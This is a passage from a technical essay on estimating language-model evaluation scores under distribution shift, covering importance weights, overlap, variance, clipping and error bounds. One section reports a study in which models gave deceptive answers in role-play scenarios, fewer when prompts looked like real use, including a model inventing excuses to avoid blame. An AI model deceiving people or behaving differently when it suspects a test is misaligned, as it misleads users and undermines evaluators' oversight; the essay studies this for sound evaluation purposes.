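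Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and on all nine the answers varied more between logged-in users than between sessions without memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models without memory named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% for logged-in users. The other four prompts were benchmark questions. On one medical question, the logged-in sessions produced all four possible answers, including some that never appeared without memory. However, the researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the answers already varied, so these four are weak evidence of how often a typical benchmark answer would change. The study also cannot separate the effect of memory from that of other features of the chat interface, such as its system prompt.

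Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a whole benchmark by running 514 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for ten simulated users. They put either an old conversation or a description of the user before each question. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with these additions than in any run without them. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with old conversations gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten runs without additions, though another ten such runs would also have produced some new answers by chance. Scores varied between simulated users by an amount comparable to the 3.7 points that separated first from fifth place on one MMLU leaderboard. An evaluator who predicts scores for logged-in users from ordinary benchmark grades could therefore have exact weights and still rank models with similar scores wrongly.

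One remedy is to include the system prompt and the conversation history in x. The same complete input then gets the same scores in both settings, provided that the model and the grader stay the same. But if every benchmark question had an empty history, the source set contains no inputs like those of returning users, and the overlap condition fails instead. The evaluator then has to rerun the source prompts with realistic histories, as Wang and colleagues did with their simulated users.

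### Features that capture what affects the score

Write h(x) for the features of a prompt. Weights computed from h(x) give the right prediction if, among prompts with the same features, the average score is the same in both distributions:

E_source[f_m(x) | h(x)] = E_target[f_m(x) | h(x)].

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) states such a condition for weights that depend on features. The features can omit a property that differs between the sets if it doesn't affect the score. They can also omit a property that affects the score if it is equally common in both sets among prompts with the same features. Omitting a property that affects the score and is more common in one set among those prompts causes an error.

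Suppose that some requests for advice are easy and others are hard, and that generator C scores 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.4 on the hard ones. If 80% of the source requests are easy, C's average on advice is 0.8, as in the original example. If only 40% of the target requests are easy, its average there is 0.6. Weights based on the three kinds still predict 0.73 for C, but its true target mean is now 0.63. If generator B does equally well on easy and hard requests, its mean stays at 0.67, so B scores higher than C even though the weights predict the opposite. A check on the shares of the three kinds would still show a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues add that performance may change because of something that isn't in the model's input. For example, whether an answer is out of date may depend on when the question is asked.

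Prompts written as tests may differ from real requests in a way that topic labels miss. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) took 371 role-playing scenarios that tempt a model to lie and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each to look more like ordinary use. They scored every prompt with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B to estimate how much a prompt resembles real use. They kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if no version scored higher. Six models then answered both the original and the rewritten prompts, and AI judges classified each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal. The judges agreed closely with two human raters on a sample of 500 answers.

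| Model | Deceptive, original prompts | Deceptive, rewritten prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 55% | 26% | −29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 40% | −23 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 76% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 55% | −36 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% | 70% | −23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 55% | −39 |

The rewritten prompts are about the same employees, tenants and athletes, so weights based on topic would all equal one and predict no change. The error would range from 3 points for GPT-OSS 20B to 39 for Llama. The predicted ranking would also be wrong, since GPT-OSS 20B goes from third least deceptive to most deceptive.

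Xiong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' ability to recognise tests, but their published examples suggest another explanation. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asked what happened, Claude 4.1 Opus made up technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended owning up. A model might respond differently when giving advice than when playing a part, whether or not it suspects a test.

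The probe's scores also suggest that test-likeness doesn't fully explain the change in deception. Rewriting raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as resembling real use from 14.8% to 26.4%. Weights based on that classification could change a predicted rate of deception by at most 11.6 points, even if deception were universal in one class and absent in the other. The deception rates of five of the six models changed by about twice that or more. For predicting scores, the cause of the change matters less than its size, which shows how much a list of topics can leave out.

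### Two worlds with the same data

Ungraded target prompts can reveal a difference in topic or style, but they contain no information about how well the generator answers them. Suppose generator C works as a support assistant in two possible cases. In the first, it runs as it did in the source evaluation, and its target mean is 0.73. In the second, the operator has added a system prompt that makes it refuse half of all requests for advice, which lowers its score on advice from 0.8 to 0.4 and its target mean to 0.53. The evaluator has the same source prompts, source grades and ungraded target prompts in both cases.

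Any method that uses only these data must give the same prediction in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 0.10 in one of them. Weighting predicts 0.73, which is correct in the first world and 0.20 too high in the second. Even a million more target prompts would not help distinguish the two worlds, but a hundred graded answers from the assistant's logs would, because their average has a standard error of about 0.05, a quarter of the gap between the worlds.

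*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) makes the same kind of argument about training classifiers. In one example, the source examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target examples all lie in a short interval, such as 0.9 to 1. The correct source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. The classifier must predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, which gets every target example wrong if the target labels are also 1. Weighted training moves the cutoff to 1 and gets them all right. If the target labels are 0 instead, the results are reversed. Training uses no target labels, so it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

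The second case breaks the covariate shift assumption, since the same number has a different label in the source and the target. Ben-David and colleagues also give a version that satisfies the assumption. They place the source examples on the odd points of a fine grid and the target examples on the even points. No point occurs in both distributions, so any labels on the even points are consistent with the assumption. Overlap fails in this version, but they note that giving each missing point a tiny probability would restore overlap without changing the outcome.

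Hardly any long prompts occur in both the scored set and the new set, so the assumption that the same prompt gets the same scores in each has almost no testable consequences. The evaluator also has to assume that similar prompts get similar scores, or that the features identify groups of prompts whose average score is stable.

Grading some target answers would expose an error in the prediction but might not explain it. Zhang and colleagues construct two processes in which a model's average error changes by the same amount. In one, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In the other, the mix of outcomes changes, which changes the inputs. Telling the two processes apart requires knowing how the data arise.

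### Hardness and impossibility results

The indistinguishable worlds described so far involve either a change in the generator's behaviour or a target whose prompts hardly occur in the source. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the difficulty remains under stronger assumptions. Even when covariate shift holds, the two distributions are closely related and a simple classifier makes no errors on the target, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

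Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, restate the result for the case in which no weight exceeds 2. With s labelled source examples and t unlabelled target examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ on every such problem if

s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|) − 2,

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, the threshold is about 775,000 examples. The number of possible prompts is far greater than a trillion.

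These theorems concern learning a classifier, but their construction also works for predicting a score. Suppose all possible prompts are divided at random into two equal halves, and the generator answers every prompt in the left half correctly and every prompt in the right half incorrectly. The source distribution covers both halves evenly, while the target distribution covers only one. Every weight is 2 or 0, so overlap is excellent, and the true target score is 1 if the target covers the left half and 0 if it covers the right. An evaluator who doesn't know the division can tell which half the target covers only if some target prompt also appears in the source set, which is unlikely until the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of possible prompts.

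Pagnoni and colleagues object that this problem would be hard even without a shift, because nobody can learn a random division from a modest number of examples. They prove that if a problem is efficiently learnable without a shift, it remains so under a shift when the weights have a ceiling, and that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the ceiling. Their objection is sound for learning but applies poorly to predicting a score. Without a shift, the evaluator could average the source grades, and a hundred of them would give a standard error of at most 0.05 however random the division. The difficulty of predicting the score therefore comes entirely from the unknown weights.

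In practice, the evaluator can estimate weights for features of prompts instead of for individual prompts. If the features sort prompts into three kinds, there are only three weights to estimate instead of an astronomical number, and a few hundred prompts are enough. In the random division, no feature would help, since prompts in the two halves look alike. Real prompts are more orderly, but how much more depends on the task and the generator and has to be measured.

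The proof by Pagnoni and colleagues also gives a bound that doesn't require estimating individual weights. If overlap and covariate shift hold and no weight exceeds W, the error rate on the target is at most W times the error rate on the source. If W is 2.5, a generator that fails on 2% of source prompts fails on at most 5% of target prompts. For generator A, which fails on 28% of source prompts, the bound is 70% and the true target error rate is 46%. The bound is therefore most useful for generators that rarely fail, and the evaluator must have some reason to believe that no weight exceeds W.

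Garg and colleagues proved that identifying a classifier's accuracy on the target is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for the target. Every method of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about the kind of shift. In their example, the same data are compatible with two assumptions that imply different error rates.

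Prompt length provides a similar example. Suppose a generator answers half of the source prompts correctly. Short prompts make up 80% of those it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, so it scores 0.8 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones. In the target set, 35% of the prompts are short. If the score depends only on length, the predicted mean is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.41. But perhaps hard questions tend to be longer, and the target has more of the questions that this generator gets wrong. If short prompts still make up 80% of those it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, the target mean *a* must satisfy 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.35, which gives *a* = 0.25. Both explanations fit the source grades and the target prompts perfectly.

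Target prompts are still necessary, even though we cannot settle such questions with them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem in which two possible targets are compatible with the same source. Without target examples, a learner cannot determine which target applies, however many labelled source examples it has.

### Bounds when part of the target has no counterpart

When overlap fails for only part of the target, the evaluator can still say something without further assumptions about the missing part. Let u be the share of the target distribution that has no counterpart in the source, and let μ_c be the generator's mean score on the covered rest. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the target mean μ satisfies

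(1 − u) μ_c ≤ μ ≤ (1 − u) μ_c + u.

The lower limit is the target mean if the generator fails on every uncovered prompt, and the upper limit is the mean if it succeeds on all of them. If 10% of the target prompts are uncovered and the rest average 0.60, the target mean lies between 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. With exact weights, the plain estimate approaches the lower limit, 0.54, because the uncovered prompts add nothing to the sum. The self-normalised estimate approaches 0.60, which equals the target mean only if the generator also averages 0.60 on the uncovered prompts.

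The width of the interval is u, and more source prompts of the same kinds will not reduce it. Sampling error in μ_c and u adds further uncertainty. The limits also make it hard to compare generators. If 10% of the target is uncovered, one generator is certain to beat another only if it leads by more than 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 on the covered prompts. If the evaluator assumes that the score on the uncovered prompts lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the interval in the example narrows to 0.57–0.62. But the source grades cannot support that assumption, because none of the source prompts are of the missing kind.

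Grading a few of the uncovered prompts is usually a better use of effort. Shi and colleagues suggest grading samples with abnormal weights conventionally and using a more diverse source set. The average of 50 graded answers has a standard error of at most 0.07. The uncovered prompts make up a tenth of the target, so this adds at most 0.007 to the standard error of the overall prediction, far less than the original uncertainty of ±0.05.

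An evaluator who cannot grade anything more can avoid the need for bounds by restricting the claim to the covered prompts. A statement that the generator averages 0.60 on target prompts similar to those in the benchmark can be accurate if the other conditions hold, but the operator of the service asked about all target prompts. The uncovered tenth is not a random sample of the target, and may be the new or unusual requests that made the operator doubt the benchmark. The covered part also depends on the source set, so restricted scores from two different benchmarks describe different groups of users' prompts and are not directly comparable. If the evaluator reports the uncovered share next to the restricted score, readers can work out the range of 0.54 to 0.64 for the whole target.

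## How much overlap and how many source prompts the estimate needs

Even with exact weights and complete overlap, the prediction may not be useful. Suppose legal questions make up 10% of the target distribution but only 0.5% of the source distribution. Each legal question in the source set has a weight of 20, and a source set of 200 prompts contains one on average. With one such question, its grade determines a tenth of the prediction. The calculations in this section treat the weights as known, so they describe the best case.

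### Variance and effective sample size

The plain estimate averages n independent terms w(x_i) y_i, each with mean μ, so its variance is

Var(plain) = (E_source[w² y²] − μ²) / n.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) also write the first term as E_target[w y²], so the variance is large when typical target prompts have large weights and the generator scores well on them.

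For the self-normalised estimate, subtracting μ gives

estimate − μ = Σ w(x_i)(y_i − μ) / Σ w(x_i) ≈ (1/n) Σ w(x_i)(y_i − μ),

because the weights sum to about n. The terms on the right average zero, which gives Owen's approximate variance, E_source[w²(y − μ)²] / n. If the weights are unrelated to the squared deviations (y − μ)², this splits into σ² E_source[w²] / n, where σ² is the variance of the grades on the target distribution. A sample of k graded target prompts would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows that n source prompts are worth

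effective sample size = n / E_source[w²]

graded target prompts. The denominator is closely related to the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

χ² = E_source[(w − 1)²] = E_source[w²] − 1.

In practice the evaluator replaces the expectations with averages over the source set, which gives (Σ w)² / Σ w². The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this formula in 1965, and Grangier and Iter derive it for weighted text.

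In the three-kind example, E_source[w²] is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.63, so 1,000 source prompts are equivalent to 613 target prompts. The full variance formula gives 588 for generator A, 576 for B and 680 for C. A and B fall below 613 because their grades vary most on requests for advice, which are heavily weighted, and C is above it because its grades vary least there. The effective sample size is convenient because it depends only on the weights, but it is only approximate for any one generator.

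When the weights are known, the better choice between a weighted source sample and a graded target sample is the one with the larger effective size. If 1,000 source prompts have an effective size of 18, it is better to grade 50 target answers when that is possible.

### Two Gaussian distributions

A simple model shows how quickly the effective sample size falls. Suppose each prompt has d numerical features that follow the normal distribution N(0, I) in the source and N(v, I) in the target. The features are independent with variance one in both, and only their means differ. Let D be the length of v, the distance between the two means. Dividing the densities gives

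w(x) = exp(v·x − D²/2).

Under the source distribution v·x is normal with mean 0 and variance D², so E_source[exp(2 v·x)] = exp(2D²), and

E_source[w²] = exp(2D² − D²) = exp(D²).

The table also gives the AUC of the best possible domain classifier. The AUC is the probability that the classifier's output is higher for a random target prompt than for a random source prompt. In this model it equals Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives the number of source prompts beyond the target's mean, where half of the target lies.

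| Distance D | E_source[w²] | Worth of 1,000 source prompts | Best AUC | Source prompts beyond the target's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 | 0.76 | 159 |
| 2 | 55 | 18 | 0.92 | 23 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

At a distance of 3, about half of the prediction depends on one or two grades, and 26% of source sets contain no prompt from that half of the target. The formula (Σ w)² / Σ w² is always at least 1, so computing it from such a source set gives a figure that is much too high.

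The match between AUC and effective sample size holds only for this model. Suppose the two distributions differ only in the share of one kind of prompt, which is 5% in the target and 0.01% in the source. The best achievable AUC is then 0.52, which suggests almost no shift. But each prompt of this kind has a weight of 500, so E_source[w²] is 26, and 1,000 source prompts give an effective sample size of only 39.

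A target that is more varied than the source causes worse trouble than a target with a different mean. If a feature has standard deviation 1 in the source and s in the target, with equal means, then

E_source[w²] = 1 / (s √(2 − s²)).

This is 1.11 at s = 1.2, 3.6 at s = 1.4, and infinite once s reaches √2. Such weights have a power-law tail, according to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), and their moments of order s²/(s² − 1) and above do not exist. This could easily matter for prompts, since a service's users may ask about a wider range of things than the benchmark's writers did.

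In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri trained classifiers on examples from two-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions, using exact importance weights. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the limit of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the classifiers learned quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, they still misclassified nearly half of the target examples after training on 5,000 examples.

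### Many small differences

In the Gaussian model, D² is the sum of the squared differences in the individual features, so many negligible differences can add up to a large one. If the mean of every feature differs by a tenth of a standard deviation, 1,000 source prompts are worth 990 with one feature, 21 with 384 independent features (D² = 3.84), and 0.04 with 1,024 (D² = 10.24). Sentence embeddings commonly have 384 or 1,024 features. Differences in spread also accumulate. A target that is 20% wider on each of 100 independent features raises E_source[w²] to about 47,000.

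D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They studied comparisons between people who received a treatment and people who did not. Many methods for such comparisons assume strict overlap, meaning that the probability of treatment given the features always lies between some η and 1 − η. For prompts, the same assumption keeps the output of an ideal domain classifier between η and 1 − η. With sets of equal size and η = 0.1, every weight lies between 1/9 and 9.

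This assumption about individual prompts severely limits how much the two sets can differ overall. If the d features are independent with variance one and η = 0.1, the difference between the two sets' means, averaged over the features, can be at most 2.67/√d. That is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.083 with 1,024. However many features there are, no classifier can tell the sets apart with more than 90% accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, E_target[log w], cannot exceed 1.76. Each feature adds to this divergence whatever new information it carries about which set a prompt came from, so the average contribution must shrink towards zero as features accumulate. For Gaussian features, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical.

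The bound on the means does not shrink if the features are so strongly correlated that a few underlying factors explain most of their variation. This may be true of some embeddings. When it isn't, adding features makes it more plausible that they capture everything relevant to the score but makes overlap less plausible, as D'Amour and colleagues describe.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, encountered this problem with prompt embeddings of 384 to 1,024 dimensions. They used the weights to build sets of candidate answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. When source and target were far apart, a new target prompt could have a weight much larger than all the source weights, and the set then had to include every possible answer to keep that probability. They replace the new prompt's weight with a regularised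 value, by default the largest weight in the source set.

### What the theorems say about sample size

Cortes and colleagues proved a bound for known weights that never exceed a ceiling W. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2W log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_source[w²] log(1/δ) / n).

The ceiling appears only in the middle term, which shrinks faster than the last term as n grows. If W = 50, E_source[w²] = 5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27. A simpler bound that uses only the ceiling gives a margin of about 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

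They also proved that the plain estimate's dependence on E_source[w²] is unavoidable. If the models under study include one that always fails, and the weights vary enough relative to their ceiling, the largest error among the plain estimates is at least √((E_source[w²] − 1) / (4n)) with some fixed positive probability. The self-normalised estimate has no error for the model that always fails, because a weighted average of identical losses equals that loss.

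If the weights have no upper limit, the bound from Cortes and colleagues requires only that E_source[w²] be finite, but its margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the margin therefore takes 6.3 times as many prompts instead of 4. The slower rate applies to a guarantee that covers a whole class of models at once. For one generator chosen in advance, the variance formula still gives an error of order n^(−1/2).

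Chatterjee and Diaconis show that n must be about exp(KL) before the estimate is likely to be close to the truth, where KL is the divergence of the target from the source. The estimate is probably close for any score that isn't too large when n is well above that number, but probably wrong for some scores when n is well below it. The result covers both the plain and the self-normalised estimate. The threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale if, over the target, log w varies little relative to its mean.

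This number can be far smaller than E_source[w²]. Take 100 independent yes-or-no traits, each present in half of the source prompts and 70% of the target prompts. Then exp(KL) is about 3,700, give or take a factor of 50, while E_source[w²] is 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few rare, enormous weights dominate the average of w² but have less effect on the average of log w. The divergence can be finite even when the variance is infinite, and the estimate then still converges. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives necessary sample sizes from several measures of distance and finds that the KL and chi-square divergences give sharper limits than symmetric measures.

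Still, exp(KL) is a poor choice of sample size. In the Gaussian model it equals exp(D²/2), which is 90 at a distance D of 3. At that distance, the theorem guarantees an average error of 0.1 only with about three billion source prompts, while the variance formula guarantees it with 810,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that they did not try to find the best error bounds.

Predicting a rare failure takes more source prompts, because the number needed then depends on how far the failing target prompts diverge from the whole source distribution. If a generator fails on one target prompt in a thousand and the failures are spread evenly, the threshold rises a thousandfold, from 1.3 to about 1,300 prompts in the three-kind example. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the necessary and sufficient parts of this result with a single condition.

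All of these results require known weights. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, instead study how many graded source examples and ungraded target examples are enough to estimate the target average of any bounded score to within ε. If both distributions are normal with identity covariance and nearby means, on the order of d/ε² examples are enough for d features. If the covariances are unknown, the number rises to the order of d²/ε².

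For other distributions, they drop every source example whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold B, chosen so that only about a fraction ε of the target distribution has ratios that large. About B²/ε² graded examples are then enough, if the estimates of the two distributions are accurate. This holds even for weights computed by dividing one fitted density by another, a method that has performed poorly in practice. They also give the first such guarantee for logistic regression, assuming that both distributions belong to the same exponential family. But the number of examples needed for logistic regression grows as ε^(−8), so halving the error would take 256 times as many.

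Their lower limit matters more for an evaluator because it applies even if both distributions are known exactly. If a share 2ε of the target has weights above B, any method needs on the order of B/ε graded examples. For example, if 10% of the target has weights above 100, those prompts make up less than 0.1% of the source, so a source set of 1,000 prompts contains fewer than one of them on average.

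Liu and colleagues prove convergence for ratios with no upper bound, provided the ratios have a finite moment of some order above two. In the model with different standard deviations, this again means s must be below √2. Their guarantee for learning from the weighted examples also requires the number of ungraded prompts to grow as a power of the number of graded ones.

### Clipping and Pareto smoothing

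Clipping replaces every weight above a ceiling c by c. It reduces the variance because no single grade can count for more than c, but it introduces a bias because the affected prompts now count for too little. For the plain estimate the bias is exactly

−E_source[max(w − c, 0) · f_m].

Suppose a generator scores 0.4 on the legal questions from the opening example and 0.8 on everything else, so its target mean is 0.76. The table shows the plain estimate's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance.

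| Ceiling | Bias | Error with 200 source prompts | Error with 2,000 source prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (largest weight 20) | 0 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| 15 | −0.01 | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

The lowest ceiling is best with 200 prompts but worst with 2,000, because the variance has fallen to a tenth while the bias has not changed. A sensible ceiling therefore rises with the size of the source set. Clipping also lowers the average weight, to 0.925 for a ceiling of 5, so the plain estimate falls even for a generator that scores the same on every prompt. The self-normalised estimate avoids this problem, but clipping pulls it towards the unweighted source mean.

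Clipping does not always help. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping fewer than the largest 1% of the weights made no difference, and clipping the largest 1% made the classifiers worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. They had better results with a method that groups weights of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. This method makes all the weights equal if there is only one group and leaves them unchanged if each prompt has its own group. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation.

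Pareto smoothing changes only the largest weights, by amounts that depend on their distribution. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible curve for the tails of distributions, to the weights above a threshold, then replaces those weights, in order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. Suppose the four weights above a threshold of 10 are 10.5, 12, 15 and 60, and the fitted curve has a scale of 5 and a shape k of 0.5. The smoothed weights are 10.7, 12.6, 16.3 and 28.3. The largest falls by about half and the others hardly change. A real application would fit the curve to many more than four weights.

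The shape k also helps identify unreliable estimates. For a power-law tail, the largest of n weights grows roughly as n^k, and the variance of the weights is infinite if k is 0.5 or more. Users of the method commonly distrust estimates with k above 0.7. In the model with different standard deviations, k is 1 − 1/s², so a target ten times as wide as the source has k = 0.99. Cortes and colleagues use the same case to show how a few extreme points can outweigh all the others. For two Gaussians that differ only in their means, every moment of the weights is finite, but at a distance of 3 a fit to 1,000 weights would still give a k of around 1.

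### Stating an interval

The usual 95% interval for the self-normalised estimate is the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, with

standard error = √(Σ w(x_i)² (y_i − estimate)²) / Σ w(x_i).

For generator A in the three-kind example, 1,000 source prompts give an estimate of 0.54 ± 0.04. To compare two generators on the same source set, the evaluator applies the formula to the differences between their grades. B's lead over A is 0.13 ± 0.05 if their successes are independent within each kind of prompt, and the interval is narrower if they tend to fail on the same prompts.

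This interval can be narrow even when the estimate is far off. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for the plain estimate, the variance computed from the sample will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by some sample size that does not depend on the two distributions. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, but their simulation shows the same problem at ordinary sizes. In the case of 100 traits, the estimated standard error stayed small for samples of up to a million, even when the actual error was large, because the sample didn't contain the rare prompts with huge weights that would have raised the standard error.

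They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this average is small, such as below 0.01. An evaluator with a single source set can compute the share once. They also give a case in which this check fails. Suppose the source has a million equally likely prompts, and the target gives half of its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A source set of 1,000 almost certainly misses that prompt, so all its weights are equal, the largest share is 0.001 and the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible. The only sign of the problem is that the average weight is 0.5 instead of 1.

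If the evaluator knows a ceiling W on the weights, they can compute bounds that hold for every sample size. One method is rejection sampling, which keeps each source prompt with probability w(x)/W. The kept prompts are an ordinary random sample from the target distribution, so standard intervals apply to their grades. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only the range of the values being averaged. The table compares 95% intervals for generator A with 1,000 source prompts and W = 2.5.

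| Method | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised estimate, normal approximation | 0.040 |
| Rejection sampling (about 400 prompts kept), Hoeffding's inequality | 0.068 |
| Plain estimate, Hoeffding's inequality | 0.107 |

Rejection sampling keeps an average of one source prompt in W, where W is the largest weight. For the legal questions W is 20, so it keeps about 100 of the 2,000 source prompts, although their effective sample size is 711.

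In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) used estimated importance weights to build such bounds for language models. They wanted to choose a system prompt that keeps some measure of harm below a limit with high probability. To handle a change in users' queries, they construct an interval around each query's true weight and use its midpoint for rejection sampling. They then compute a bound from the kept queries and widen it to allow for errors in the weights.

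They tested this with Flan-T5-XXL, an early open model, and a classifier that rated the toxicity of its answers from 0 to 1. The source set was 40,000 scored queries from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the target set was 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used a fifth of each set to train a domain classifier on embeddings. The median toxicity on held-out target queries was 0.00083. The bound that ignored the shift was 0.00078, too low by only 0.00005. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was almost 19 times the true value. This one test shows that the method can give a valid bound, but it is weak evidence that the correction was necessary, since the uncorrected bound missed by so little.

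The guarantee requires strong assumptions: covariate shift, smoothness of both densities, and intervals that contain the true weights of all queries at once with a chosen probability. If ε is the width of the widest interval, the correction moves the estimated share of answers below any given toxicity by ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 11 percentage points. A bound on the median becomes uninformative when ε exceeds 1/3, and at ε = 0.5 the correction reaches 100 points, which makes every bound uninformative. Because ε limits the absolute error, a weight of 20 must be estimated to within the same margin as a weight of 1. For the legal questions, whose weight is 20, an interval of width 0.1 would mean knowing the weight to within 0.25%. That would take a very large number of prompts, since only one source prompt in 200 is a legal question.

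## How errors in the weights change the predictions for different models

An error in one set of weights affects the predictions for every generator graded on the source set. How much it raises or lowers each prediction depends on how that generator's score varies from prompt to prompt.

### The error as a covariance

Write ŵ(x) for the estimated weight of a prompt and w(x) for the true one. With a large source set, the prediction for generator m approaches E_source[ŵ f_m], while the true target mean is E_source[w f_m]. The error is the difference,

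E_source[(ŵ − w) f_m].

If both sets of weights average one over the source distribution, ŵ − w averages zero. When one factor averages zero, the average of a product is the covariance of the two factors, so

error for generator m = Cov_source(ŵ − w, f_m).

This assumes that overlap and covariate shift hold, so only the weights are wrong. The self-normalised estimate divides by the average weight, so in a large sample it meets the condition that ŵ averages 1, but the plain estimate may not meet it. If ŵ averages 1.1, the plain estimate has an extra error of 0.1 times the generator's source mean, or 0.07 for generator A in the three-kind example.

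Suppose the evaluator in that example thinks the target consists of 30% factual questions, 30% explanations and 40% requests for advice, when the true shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The weights are then 0.6, 1 and 2 instead of 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

| Generator | Unweighted source mean | Prediction with the wrong weights | True target mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
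| B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

The evaluator has in effect replaced a tenth of the target prompts, all requests for advice, with factual questions. The error in each generator's prediction is therefore a tenth of the difference between its scores on factual questions and on advice. A scores 0.6 higher on factual questions, so its prediction is 0.06 too high, while C scores 0.2 lower on them, so its prediction is 0.02 too low. C still comes first, but its lead over B shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02.

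### Which predictions suffer most

If a generator scores the same on every prompt, its scores don't covary with the errors in the weights, so its predicted score is correct however wrong the weights are. For other generators, the errors matter only if scores vary along the dimension that the evaluator misjudged. For example, if the evaluator overestimates the share of Polish prompts, the predicted score will be too low for a generator that does worse on Polish prompts than on others.

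A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives a bound:

|error for generator m| ≤ sd(ŵ − w) · sd(f_m),

with both standard deviations taken over the source distribution. In the example, sd(ŵ − w) is 0.26, and sd(f_m) is 0.23 for A and 0.08 for B and C. The bounds are 0.060 for A and 0.021 for the other two, barely above the actual errors.

The bound is often much looser than that. If the features detect only requests for advice, the weights are 0.625, 0.625 and 2.5. Then sd(ŵ − w) is again 0.26, but A's prediction is only 0.02 too high, because factual questions and explanations get the same weight and A does well on both.

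Another bound uses t, the share of the target that the estimated mix misplaces. This share is half the average of |ŵ − w| over the source distribution. The error is at most t times the gap between the generator's highest and lowest scores. In the example, t is 0.1, so no generator's prediction can be off by more than 0.1.

An evaluator doesn't know w, so can only try plausible values of t or sd(ŵ − w). The score function f_m is also uncertain, because single grades vary more than expected scores do. Model A's right-or-wrong grades have a standard deviation of 0.45, about twice that of its expected scores, so a bound computed from raw grades is about twice as loose. Averaging the grades within each kind of prompt brings the bound closer to the true value.

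Errors in the weights can change the predictions less for very strong and very weak generators than for those with average scores near the middle of the range. If a generator's scores lie between 0 and 1 and its source mean is p, sd(f_m) is at most √(p(1 − p)). With the same weight errors as before, the prediction can change by at most 0.13 for a generator that averages 0.5 and by at most 0.04 for one that averages 0.98.

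Wrong weights can still give better predictions than no weights. The weights of 0.6, 1 and 2 each lie two thirds of the way from 1 to the true weight, so each prediction lies two thirds of the way from the source mean to the target mean. Every generator's error is a third of what it would be without weighting.

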